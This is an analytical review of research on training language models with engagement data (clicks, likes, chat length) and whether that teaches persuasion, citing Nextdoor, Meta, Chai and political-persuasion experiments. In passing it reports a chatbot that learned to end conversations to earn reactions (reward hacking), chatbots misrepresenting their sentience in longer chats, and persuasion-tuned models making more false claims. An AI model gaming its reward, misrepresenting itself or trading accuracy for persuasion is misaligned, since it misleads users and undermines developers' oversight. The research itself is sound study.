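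Singh and colleagues defend the design by saying that the judge is meant to measure success under ideal conditions. They add that its rankings agree with human evaluations and with measures of how closely the rewrites match the companies' better-liked tweets. Those measures have the same weakness as the earlier paper's writing test, because they reward similarity to an existing tweet. The human evaluations tested whether models could predict people's responses, and none had people choose between the trained model's tweets and GPT-4o's.

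A judge built on a different base model and trained on different companies' tweets would share fewer mistakes with the model it judges. A company could run a better test by posting randomly chosen rewrites and counting the likes per view, though that would still measure only engagement.

### Tests beyond company tweets

The paper's appendix reports how well the training transferred to other tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the row on opinions, which gives a rank correlation where 1 would be perfect. The third column shows a version whose training also included explanations, written by Vicuna, of why one tweet had beaten another:

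| Task | Vicuna | Trained with pairs | With explanations | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user upvoted a caption | 49 | 59 | 63 | 65 (GPT-4o) |
| Opinion after reading an argument | 0.07 | 0.47 (version not specified) | – | 0.51 (GPT-4o) |
| Views of a company blog post | 49.7 | 61.7 | 68.8 | 64.7 (GPT-4) |
| Time readers spent on the post | 38.9 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 47.2 (GPT-4) |

The trained models did better than Vicuna on all four tasks and came close to or beat much larger models. But in every task the model only had to predict a response, not write anything.

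The caption data came from an app that writes social media captions for its users, so an upvote came from the person who had asked for the caption, not from a reader it was meant to influence. The reasons Singh and colleagues list for an upvote include "Prompt accurately interpreted" and "Production ready", which describe a useful writing tool.

The opinion task is the only one that involves changes of mind. It uses Anthropic's records of people's views before and after they read an argument. The model received each person's starting opinion, on a scale from 1 to 7, and predicted the final one. A rule that repeated the starting opinion would do well if most people's opinions changed little, but the paper does not report how well such a rule did. In a fairer test, the model would predict the change.

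The blog results also need a better baseline. The researchers divided posts into the lowest 30%, the middle 50% and the top 20%, and gave 33% as the score for guessing. If the test posts had the same mix, a model that always answered "medium" would score 50%. By that standard, the trained models learned something about views but almost nothing about reading time. The prompts for this task included each post's title, author, date and tags but not its text, so the models could not judge how well it was written.

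One transfer test did involve writing: the models adapted a tweet from one of a company's accounts for another with a different audience, such as from Greenpeace India to Greenpeace USA. The model trained with pairs scored 1136 and GPT-4o scored 1241, so GPT-4o would win about 65% of the time. The version trained without pairs also beat the model trained with them, scoring 1178. The same judge scored this test, and any bias it had toward the trained model was not enough to make that model win.

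### Engagement or persuasion

Singh and colleagues address the objection that they measured engagement and called it persuasion. They accept that the training tasks predict engagement but argue that the skill carries over to many kinds of persuasion tasks. As evidence, they cite a correlation of 0.69 between the models' rankings in PersuasionArena and in the transfer tests. On the measure they used, this means about 85% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on both.

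Agreement between model rankings on different tests is weak evidence of a specific skill in persuasion. More capable models tend to do better on most language tasks, so the rankings would often agree even if none of the tests measured persuasion.

The Twitter data also doesn't record whether anyone bought a product, gave to Greenpeace or changed their view of climate policy after reading a tweet. It covers single messages in English, and the researchers did not study how the effect of a rewrite varies between audiences.

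They also point to OpenAI's tests, which used arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. GPT-4o had a win rate of 78.1% in those tests, similar to the 71% that PersuasionArena implies for it against GPT-3.5. This suggests that the judge can rank general-purpose models sensibly. It doesn't show whether the judge overrates a model trained on the same likes, because neither GPT-4o nor GPT-3.5 had that training.

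## Writing for clicks, replies and longer chats

A company with its own app can show different messages to random groups of users and count what they do next. Nextdoor, Meta and the chatbot company Chai have published such tests. In all three, using reaction data to choose the text or train the model that wrote it raised engagement, from 1% more visits on Nextdoor to conversations about 50% longer on Chai. None of the three reported whether anyone changed their mind. Most academic studies have used a program in place of a real audience, so the gains they report are predictions.

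### The training loop

In most of these systems, a language model generates drafts and a reward model scores them. The system then either sends the highest-scoring draft (best-of-n selection) or uses the scores to update the language model and starts again (reinforcement learning).

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, to keep it from learning odd text that the reward model overrates:

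adjusted score = reward − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

The two probabilities are how likely the language model is to write the text now and how likely it was before training. The developer chooses β. If β is 0.1 and an advertisement has become eight times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. The advertisement's reward must be about 0.21 higher than that of typical text to make up for this penalty.

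Best-of-n selection needs no penalty because every candidate comes from the unchanged model, but this also limits the texts it can select. Text that the model would write once in a thousand tries has only a 0.4% chance of appearing among four candidates.

### Email subject lines on Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, emails its users single posts that might interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. When the company had ChatGPT write the subject lines instead, they were more informative but drew fewer clicks. "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got 56% of the click rate of the post's own opening, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that ChatGPT's version looked like marketing.

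They trained a reward model to choose between a line written by ChatGPT and the post's opening. For each post, they emailed ChatGPT's line to some users and the opening to others. They kept posts with at least 300 emails and a difference in click rates of more than 10%, which gave about 50,000 training examples. The reward model, a small version of GPT-3, picked the line with the higher click rate 66.9% of the time, compared with 42.5% for GPT-3.5 without this training.

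The table shows how each method changed the number of visits to Nextdoor, compared with always using the post's opening:

| Method | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes the line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT picks out part of the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between ChatGPT's pick and the opening | +1% |

Weekly active users also rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The improvement from −2.8% to +1% overstates the reward model's benefit, because most of it could have come from going back to the post's opening when ChatGPT's line was worse. The 1% gain over the old method is a fairer measure. The reward model selected ChatGPT's line in only 37% of the cases where that line was better.

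The best of five ChatGPT drafts had a reward score 42% higher on average than a single draft, but live tests with three or five drafts showed no clear further gain in visits. Zeng and colleagues suspect technical noise in that experiment. Alternatively, the extra drafts may mainly have created more chances for the reward model to score one incorrectly.

Nextdoor also fine-tuned a language model on the winning lines. The reward model scored its output at least as high as the post's opening in 84% of cases, but about 72% of those lines were identical to the opening. The fine-tuned model had mostly learned to copy the old method, so Nextdoor did not use it.

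### Advertisements on Facebook

Meta ran the largest live test. Its advertising software suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind this tool on click-through rates (clicks divided by views).

Their training data came from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. Pairs of these texts are much more closely matched than the company tweets that Singh and colleagues used. The pairs are still not randomized, because Meta's delivery system favors versions that perform well, so two texts may have reached different people. A reward model trained to compare the texts in a pair ranked similar advertisements better than one trained to predict each text's click-through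 rate separately.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with penalties for drift and for length, the latter because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. They called the result AdLlama. They compared it with the version they had started from, which had learned to imitate selected advertisements but had not been trained on clicks. Training on click data was therefore the main difference between the two, which makes this the cleanest of the live tests, although it lacks a control version trained on shuffled click data.

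For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models. AdLlama raised the average advertiser's click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The estimate is imprecise, as the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

Some of the gain may come from advertisers creating more versions of their advertisements, rather than from better writing. Those with AdLlama created about 19.9 versions each, 18.5% more than the 16.8 created by those without it. Meta's software shows the best-performing versions more often, so having more to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better.

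Clicks were also a proxy for purchases, which are what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues explain that purchases per view would have been a better measure, but that purchases are too rare to give a clear training signal. Some of the extra clicks may have come from curious people who bought nothing.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Chai runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used best-of-n selection to make these chats more engaging. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It wrote four replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest reward.

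The reward model learned from 50 million partial conversations. The researchers tried two main labels. One recorded whether the user kept chatting after a reply, and the other whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They tested reward models trained on each label, and on both together, on new users for 30 days. The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

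| Reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. A user may keep typing because a reply ends on a question or a cliffhanger, or because they are trying to get the chatbot back on track. Asking for a different reply is a more direct sign of dissatisfaction than continuing to type.

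Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Writing eight drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by 6.9%, but adding two seconds of delay shortened them by 6.1%.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, but the largest gain described in the text is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The text also has placeholders such as "X%" where some results should be, so its exact figures may be unreliable. The finding that conversations got longer is more reliable, since it appeared in many separate tests with thousands of users each.

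Irvine and colleagues assume that people chat longer when they enjoy it, but they did not ask users how the chats affected them. People may also chat longer for less welcome reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had often talked to chatbots at great length. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and such messages may simply be more common when people are already absorbed in a chat. But if the messages do prolong chats, rewarding a model for longer conversations would favor them.

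### Other live tests

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. The researchers randomly assigned users to the original model or to one of two trained versions. The version that put moderate weight on predicted Loves got 9.7% more Loves than the original, and the version that put more weight on them got 28% more.

The second version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, possibly because people often "love" a warm goodbye. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. Chai's reward for continued chatting would have discouraged this habit.

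A chatbot can also bring people back without taking up more of their time. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users per group, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a newly trained chatbot with the one already in use. With the new chatbot, the share of users who returned was 2.2 percentage points higher after one day and 2.6 points higher after seven. The total time people spent chatting did not change.

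*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers repeated updates to character chatbots, separates two measures of engagement for this reason. "Breadth" is how regularly people use the chatbot, and "depth" is how much they use it, averaged over those who use it at all. Depth alone can be misleading. If 50 people send ten messages each and 50 send two, the average is six. If an update then drives away all the light users, depth rises to ten, while breadth falls and the total drops from 600 messages to 500.

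Engagement data can also influence a chatbot that was never trained on it. Li and Nath (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, built a program that predicts how engaging users will find a new version of an assistant. They checked it against 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments and concluded it was good enough to decide which versions to test first. They used it to choose among versions saved during training and to adjust the assistant's standing instructions. If a company keeps releasing whichever version scores highest, this is a slow form of best-of-n selection on whole models.

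### Software in place of an audience

Tests without live users are cheaper, but the program that stands in for the audience may reward things that real people would not.

In *PopALM*, Yu, Li and Xu (2024) trained models to write replies that would get many likes on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. They trained a reward model on pairs of replies to the same post, so the topic was fixed but the replies' authors and posting times could differ. They then used the reward model to train ChatGLM, a Chinese-English language model, with reinforcement learning.

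To deal with noise in the like counts, they kept only the third of generated replies with the highest rewards at each step. They took a low reward to mean that the reward model's prediction was uncertain, but it can also mean that the model predicts with high confidence that a reply will do poorly. If the reward model has learned a wrong pattern, this filter keeps the replies that fit it.

The main test measured word overlap between the model's replies and real popular ones. PopALM scored 21.5, compared with 20.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 19.7 after fine-tuning alone. Its training included a bonus for this kind of overlap, so a small gain on this test is not surprising.

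Human raters saw a larger difference. They rated from 1 to 5 how popular replies to 100 posts might become. The original ChatGLM scored 1.75, the fine-tuned version 2.11, the version with ordinary reinforcement learning 2.26 and PopALM 2.89. In reply to a post about a volunteer who had leaked exam questions, the original model summarized the news, while PopALM wrote "Volunteers need training. Fair exams should be a guarantee!" However, the raters had backgrounds in language technology and may not share the tastes of Weibo's users.

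*Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* (Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) replaced the whole audience with a simulated network. Each simulated user has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor), and a program scores each post on the same scale based on how positive it sounds. Users react if the post's score is within 0.2 of their opinion, and their followers then see the post too.

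If four users with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 all see a post, a positive one scored 0.8 gets one reaction and a negative one scored 0.2 gets three. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model toward negative posts. In the experiments, Google's small Gemma model, which usually wrote positive posts, switched to negative ones when most of the network was negative. It also adapted to two communities from a real Twitter network about Brexit, though the reactions there were still simulated.

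The result shows that a model can learn an audience's mood from reaction counts alone. It shows little about persuasion, because the simulated users' opinions do not change in response to a post, and an insult earns as many reactions as a careful argument if they sound equally negative. The reward also includes a readability formula, but it gives higher scores to harder text. Lengthening the average sentence from 10 to 20 words adds 3.9 points.

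A model trained on real conversations can also pick up other habits of the people who wrote them. In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on Reddit conversations and used it to train a language model. The trained model did better on tests of humor and engagement and reasoned about as well as before. The researchers aimed to improve its sense of tone and context, but its levels of toxicity and bias also shifted in line with the Reddit data.

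### Tailoring posts to an audience

In *From Latent Influence to Language*, Lei, Dang and colleagues (2026) built a system to tailor advertisements to particular groups. They collected tweets from about 124,000 people interested in movies and 90,000 interested in SpaceX, and trained a program to predict how far a post would spread within each group. The system looks for features that the program associates with wide sharing and describes them in words. GPT-4o uses these descriptions to rewrite an advertisement in several ways, an image generator adds pictures, and the system picks the version with the highest predicted spread.

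The rewrites raised predicted spread by 16.5% for movie fans and 40.7% for SpaceX fans, compared with 4.5% and 12.0% for the best rival system. However, the same program chose the winning versions and graded them. Keeping the best of the same number of ordinary GPT-4o rewrites still raised predicted spread by 8.0% and 23.8%. About half of the gain therefore came from the selection step.

Lei and colleagues also asked 50 movie fans which of two posts they would rather share or comment on. The fans chose the new system's post over the rival's 64% of the time. Their choices are better evidence than the predicted scores, although people do not always share what they say they would.

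The rewrites' average similarity to the original advertisements was also lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.86 for the rival. One rewrite changed a factual claim. The original advertisement, for a retirement service, stated that 89% of clients felt more confident within 30 days. The rewrite compared retirement planning to a stressful movie and claimed that 89% felt "calmer and more confident".

Engagement can guide image generators in the same way. In *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025) trained a model called EngageNet to predict the likes on images that companies had posted on Twitter. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real figures, after adjusting for each company's usual number of likes, compared with 0.06 for a version trained on random scores. Without the company's name and the date, the correlation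 fell to 0.45, so EngageNet relied partly on information outside the picture. The researchers used its scores to train an image generator and to compare generators.

### Where the loop breaks

Reward models go out of date when tastes change. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that what people find engaging differs between platforms and over time. Nextdoor therefore checks its reward model every day against new click data. To collect the data, it shows one group of users only subject lines taken from the openings of posts, and another group only subject lines written by ChatGPT. If the reward model's accuracy drops by more than 10%, Nextdoor retrains it. AdLlama, by contrast, was trained once on past advertisements. Jiang and colleagues note that repeated training on new results would help it follow trends.

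Rewarding clicks can also favor clickbait. One Nextdoor post opened with "Good morning neighbors." For the email's subject line, the reward model selected "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", which also got more clicks from real users. That line was probably useful too, since it told neighbors what the post was about. Nextdoor had told ChatGPT to take subject lines from the post without editing them, which limits how misleading they can be. But people click before they know whether the email matches its subject line, so a reward model trained only on clicks cannot learn to avoid disappointing them.

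A new style might also work only until people get used to it. The live tests show little sign of this, but they were short. At Chai, the relative gain in returning users kept growing throughout the 30 days. The gap in percentage points may not have grown, because fewer users remain each day. For example, if retention is 44% instead of 40% on the first day and 13% instead of 10% on the last, the relative gain rises from 10% to 30% while the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. Meta's test lasted ten weeks, but its main result is a single average over that period, which cannot show whether the effect faded.

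### AI writing without engagement training

Text from ordinary language models may already draw more reactions. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much AI had contributed to each of 995,629 LinkedIn posts. Posts that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got about 1.5% more reactions and comments.

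Posts with higher AI scores were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. These and a few other simple features explained 92% of the association. Length alone explained 60%, while the requests explained only about 5%.

The study is correlational, and Wu and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to use AI for posts they especially want to succeed. The detector also wrongly classed 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release as AI-generated, so it may partly measure a polished writing style that some people already had.

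Ordinary AI writing does not always draw more engagement than human writing. ChatGPT's subject lines, for example, reduced visits to Nextdoor. A model trained on engagement is therefore better compared with its earlier version, as in Meta's test, than with human writers.

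## Drawing a reaction and changing a mind

Advertisers, charities and campaigns usually want purchases, donations or votes, and engagement is only a step toward them. If messages that drew many likes also changed many minds, a model could learn persuasion from like counts. Singh and colleagues rely on this link when they treat a tweet's likes as a measure of its persuasiveness. Studies that measured both engagement and persuasion have mostly found a weak link between them, and sometimes a negative one.

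### The same messages, measured both ways

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six short posts that asked for donations to six cancer research charities. People had written half of the posts and GPT-4.5 the other half. Readers could press Like, Neutral or Dislike, rated how persuasive each post was, and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The table shows how closely the three measures were correlated:

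| Measures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and donations | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Rated persuasiveness and donations | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Likes and rated persuasiveness | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Readers tended to give more to charities whose posts they liked, but likes accounted for only about 7–10% of the variation in donations. Asking people directly whether a post made them want to donate predicted donations only slightly better.

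In the second experiment, AI posts received more likes and larger donations than human posts. The average AI post received 13.3% of a reader's bonus, and the average human post 10.5%. Likes and donations matched less closely when posts tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religion were compared with generic ones. Tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, averaged over human and AI writers, but among the AI posts, likes for the two versions did not differ significantly.

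Every reader saw appeals, so the experiments can't show how much any post raised giving compared with no appeal. The correlations are also based on individual readers' responses, which are noisy. A post's average likes might predict its average donations better, and a developer who trains on like counts would be using averages.

In *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads*, Tucker (2015) compared the persuasiveness of 400 commercial video advertisements with the number of views they had attracted online. A random half of the people surveyed saw one of the advertisements, the other half saw a similar placebo video, and everyone then answered questions about the product. Advertisements were on average 10% less persuasive for every million views. If an advertisement with few views raised interest in a product by 5 points, a typical one with a million views would have raised it by about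 4.5.

The exceptions were advertisements that drew many comments as well as views, and those whose comments named the product. Tucker found signs that these ads had spread because they were funny, while less persuasive ads had spread because they were outrageous. The text of comments may therefore be a better guide to persuasion than the number of views. Comments were also the more useful reaction data for Behavior-LLaVA, the model that learned to recognize emotion.

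Peer-reviewed evidence on political advertisements is less direct. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which Florida ZIP codes would get a Democratic-leaning group's advertisements on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 election. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, but the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to decide a close race. The group also paid for those views, so the number of views is a poor measure of how engaging the advertisements were.

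*No Better Than Soup?* (Barrett and McGregor, 2025) tested Facebook advertisements from the 2020 Biden and Trump campaigns in a survey experiment. Some aimed to persuade voters, and others to raise money or collect email addresses. The experiment found no significant effects on persuasion or on the campaigns' other goals, so it can't show whether advertisements that persuade well are also good at raising money or collecting email addresses.

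Strategists at Harmony Labs compared engagement and persuasion directly, using a series of Facebook videos. Campaigns and Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* reports that viral videos were not necessarily persuasive, and that in some cases more views could mean less persuasive power. This is a magazine's account of an industry test, so it is weaker evidence than Tucker's study.

### More engagement, less support

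A message can also gain engagement while losing support. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) paid to show posts about racial justice from the campaign group Color of Change to about a million Facebook users. They randomly assigned users to see the same post with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each.

Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, and clicks to the group's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on either. In a separate survey experiment with similar posts and comments, opposing comments reduced donations to the group by 7.2% and made people's attitudes less progressive.

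The extra engagement came mainly from conservative areas, where people had engaged least with the posts to begin with. Some of it probably came from people who agreed with the critics. Anger does not seem to explain the fall in donations. Opposing comments angered Democrats more than Republicans, but the fall in donations did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A reward model trained on the Facebook results would have scored the posts with opposing comments highest, but those posts reduced donations to the group in the survey. However, Donati and Song measured engagement and donations in different groups of people. They also varied the comments rather than the post's wording, which a language model would control.

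*Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed outrage got more likes and reposts, and petitions whose posts spread further got more signatures. But among petitions whose posts had spread equally far, those with more outrage in their posts got fewer signatures.

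If an angry post reaches 20,000 people and 1% sign, while a calm post reaches 10,000 and 2% sign, each brings in 200 signatures. But the angry post will probably have far more likes, so a model trained on likes would learn to write the angry one, and the petition would gain no extra signatures. The study is correlational, so the petitions that attract outrage may also differ in other ways, such as how many people agree with them.

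### Emotional appeals

Emotional posts often draw more reactions, so training on reactions is likely to make a model's writing more emotional. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that this would make the writing slightly more persuasive in some cases and less persuasive in others.

The best-known evidence is on fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments on more than 27,000 people. Appeals to fear changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations more than comparison messages. They worked better when they also included advice on what to do about the danger.

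Charity appeals often describe one named victim instead of giving statistics. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, found that this increased giving on average, but the correlation was only about 0.05. Daniel O'Keefe's review of experiments on guilt, *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), found that more explicit appeals made people feel guiltier but were less persuasive. A model rewarded for making readers feel guilty could therefore get better at that while raising less money.

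Outrage can also fail to convince onlookers. The British Psychological Society summarized research in which people saw a few angry replies to someone's offensive post. The researchers concluded that outrage had "limited efficacy" in persuading people that the poster had done wrong, and suspected that thousands of replies would create more sympathy for the poster.

Other emotions may increase both reactions and support. In *How Do Moral Emotions Shape Political Participation?*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that concern for other people's suffering in Korean and English petitions was associated with more signatures and more sharing on social media. Training on shares might teach a model something useful for writing that kind of petition.

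*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which AI chatbots talked to British adults about real petitions. The experiment tested eight strategies, including stirring people's emotions, helping them plan how to act, and giving them facts about the issue. All eight raised the share of people who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. A combination of all the strategies did best, facts about the issue did worst, and the emotional strategy was not among the top three.

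Giving facts was nevertheless among the best strategies for changing people's attitudes to the petition. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. But it was also close to zero (0.05) in an earlier experiment with 15 combinations of models and instructions.

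Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it. People mostly like posts they agree with, so likes might be a better guide to which messages get supporters to act than to which ones change opponents' minds.

### Training on measured changes of mind

A developer who wants a persuasive model can train it on how far people's opinions moved instead of on likes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. A control group gave both ratings without a persuasive conversation.

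The researchers used the results in two ways. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger 405B, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted from a partial conversation how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

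The table shows the effect of each method in percentage points:

| Method | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | +0.63 | – |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For comparison, models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving a model personal information about the user added about 0.4 points.

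The commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies to the same message were more alike. Best-of-n selection can't help much if all the candidates are equally persuasive.

Fine-tuning may have failed because opinions also move for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. Some of the conversations that seemed most persuasive were probably with people who were easily persuaded or who answered carelessly the first time. Fine-tuning also used only successful conversations, which is the same weakness as training only on popular posts. The reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful conversations.

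The experiment doesn't show how much of the reward model's gain came from the opinion data. GPT-4o was more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and might have picked better replies even without this training. It would be useful to test GPT-4o on the same replies without the opinion training, and then after training on likes instead. The second test would come close to answering whether engagement data helps persuasion.

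### Facts, strategies and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, more than with any other strategy. Two strategies from psychology did worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making an argument.

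Models generally persuaded more people when their instructions led them to make more factual claims, with each extra claim worth about 0.3 points. The short popular tweets that Xing and colleagues used for training are written in a very different style. A model that learned to write like them would have little room for evidence.

The reward model also made the open models include more claims, but only 1.15 more per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Unless the reward model chose claims that were much more effective than average, it must also have learned to recognize other features of a persuasive reply.

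Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models moved opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation. Roughly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

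The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information increased its false claims but not its persuasive effect. A model that produces many facts quickly may simply get more of them wrong.

### A second study with different results

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that fine-tuning helped and that a method using measured opinion change did not. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to one of five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny and whether to add judges to the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each one. The table gives the average change on the study's rating scale:

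| Source of the text | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The fine-tuned model after preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments added 0.076, or 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers, added only 0.007. Here each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved its readers more. The training raises the probability of that argument relative to the other, up to a target set by the developer. At one of the settings the researchers tried, the target was a ratio between the two probabilities about 2.7 times as large as before.

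Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned the model on arguments from Anthropic's records but left out readers' ratings, so it learned from arguments written to persuade without learning which ones had worked. The fine-tuning result is therefore not evidence for training on changes of mind. They used the ratings only in preference optimization. In the clean test described at the start, the copy trained on posts without labels is there to measure the gain that comes from the text alone.

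The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | A conversation, seven turns on average | Ten texts, read for at least 45 seconds each |
| Model before persuasion training | Trained for ordinary conversation | Trained on conspiracy websites |
| Fine-tuning examples | Conversations chosen because opinions moved | Arguments, without readers' ratings |
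| Use of measured opinion change | A reward model chose among replies | Pairs of arguments adjusted the model |
| Size | 27,605 people in the study that compared the two methods | 835 people |

The starting model may explain much of the difference in fine-tuning. A model trained on conspiracy websites had more to learn about writing a clear argument than one already trained for conversation. Its earlier training had also used instructions to give an opinion on a text, while fine-tuning used instructions to make a text more persuasive.

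The preference result is too uncertain to show that the method doesn't work. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.06, so the true gain could be almost as large as fine-tuning's. The researchers also reused the fine-tuning data for this stage and set a learning rate at least ten times lower than any they tried for fine-tuning, so the model may have changed very little.

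It is surprising that GPT-4's personalized arguments had no more effect than neutral text in the smaller study, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller study's texts may have been unusually unpersuasive, or its rating method may have been unusually poor at detecting change. The researchers also did not preregister the study by publishing their plan in advance.

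### How good a guide likes would need to be

Best-of-n selection makes it possible to estimate how much a weak guide to persuasion could help. Suppose a chatbot writes n drafts that differ in how persuasive they are, and a reward model scores them using a proxy such as predicted likes. The expected gain from sending the draft with the highest score is:

gain = correlation × spread × expected maximum

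The correlation is between the drafts' scores and their true persuasive effects, and the spread is the standard deviation of those effects. The expected maximum is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20.

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that their scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution. A draft that scores one standard deviation above the mean then has a true effect that is, on average, higher than the mean by the correlation times the spread of true effects. With 12 drafts, the winning score averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.63 times that amount.

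These illustrative figures use 12 drafts and a spread of 2 percentage points:

| Correlation between score and persuasive effect | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 0.3 points |
| 0.3 | 1.0 point |
| 0.5 | 1.6 points |
| 1 (a perfect guide) | 3.3 points |

Writing more drafts does little to make up for a poor proxy. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 12 to 100 drafts raises the gain only from 0.3 to 0.5 points. If the most engaging drafts are slightly less persuasive, as the widely viewed advertisements in Tucker's study were, choosing them makes the chatbot less persuasive, and writing more drafts increases the loss.

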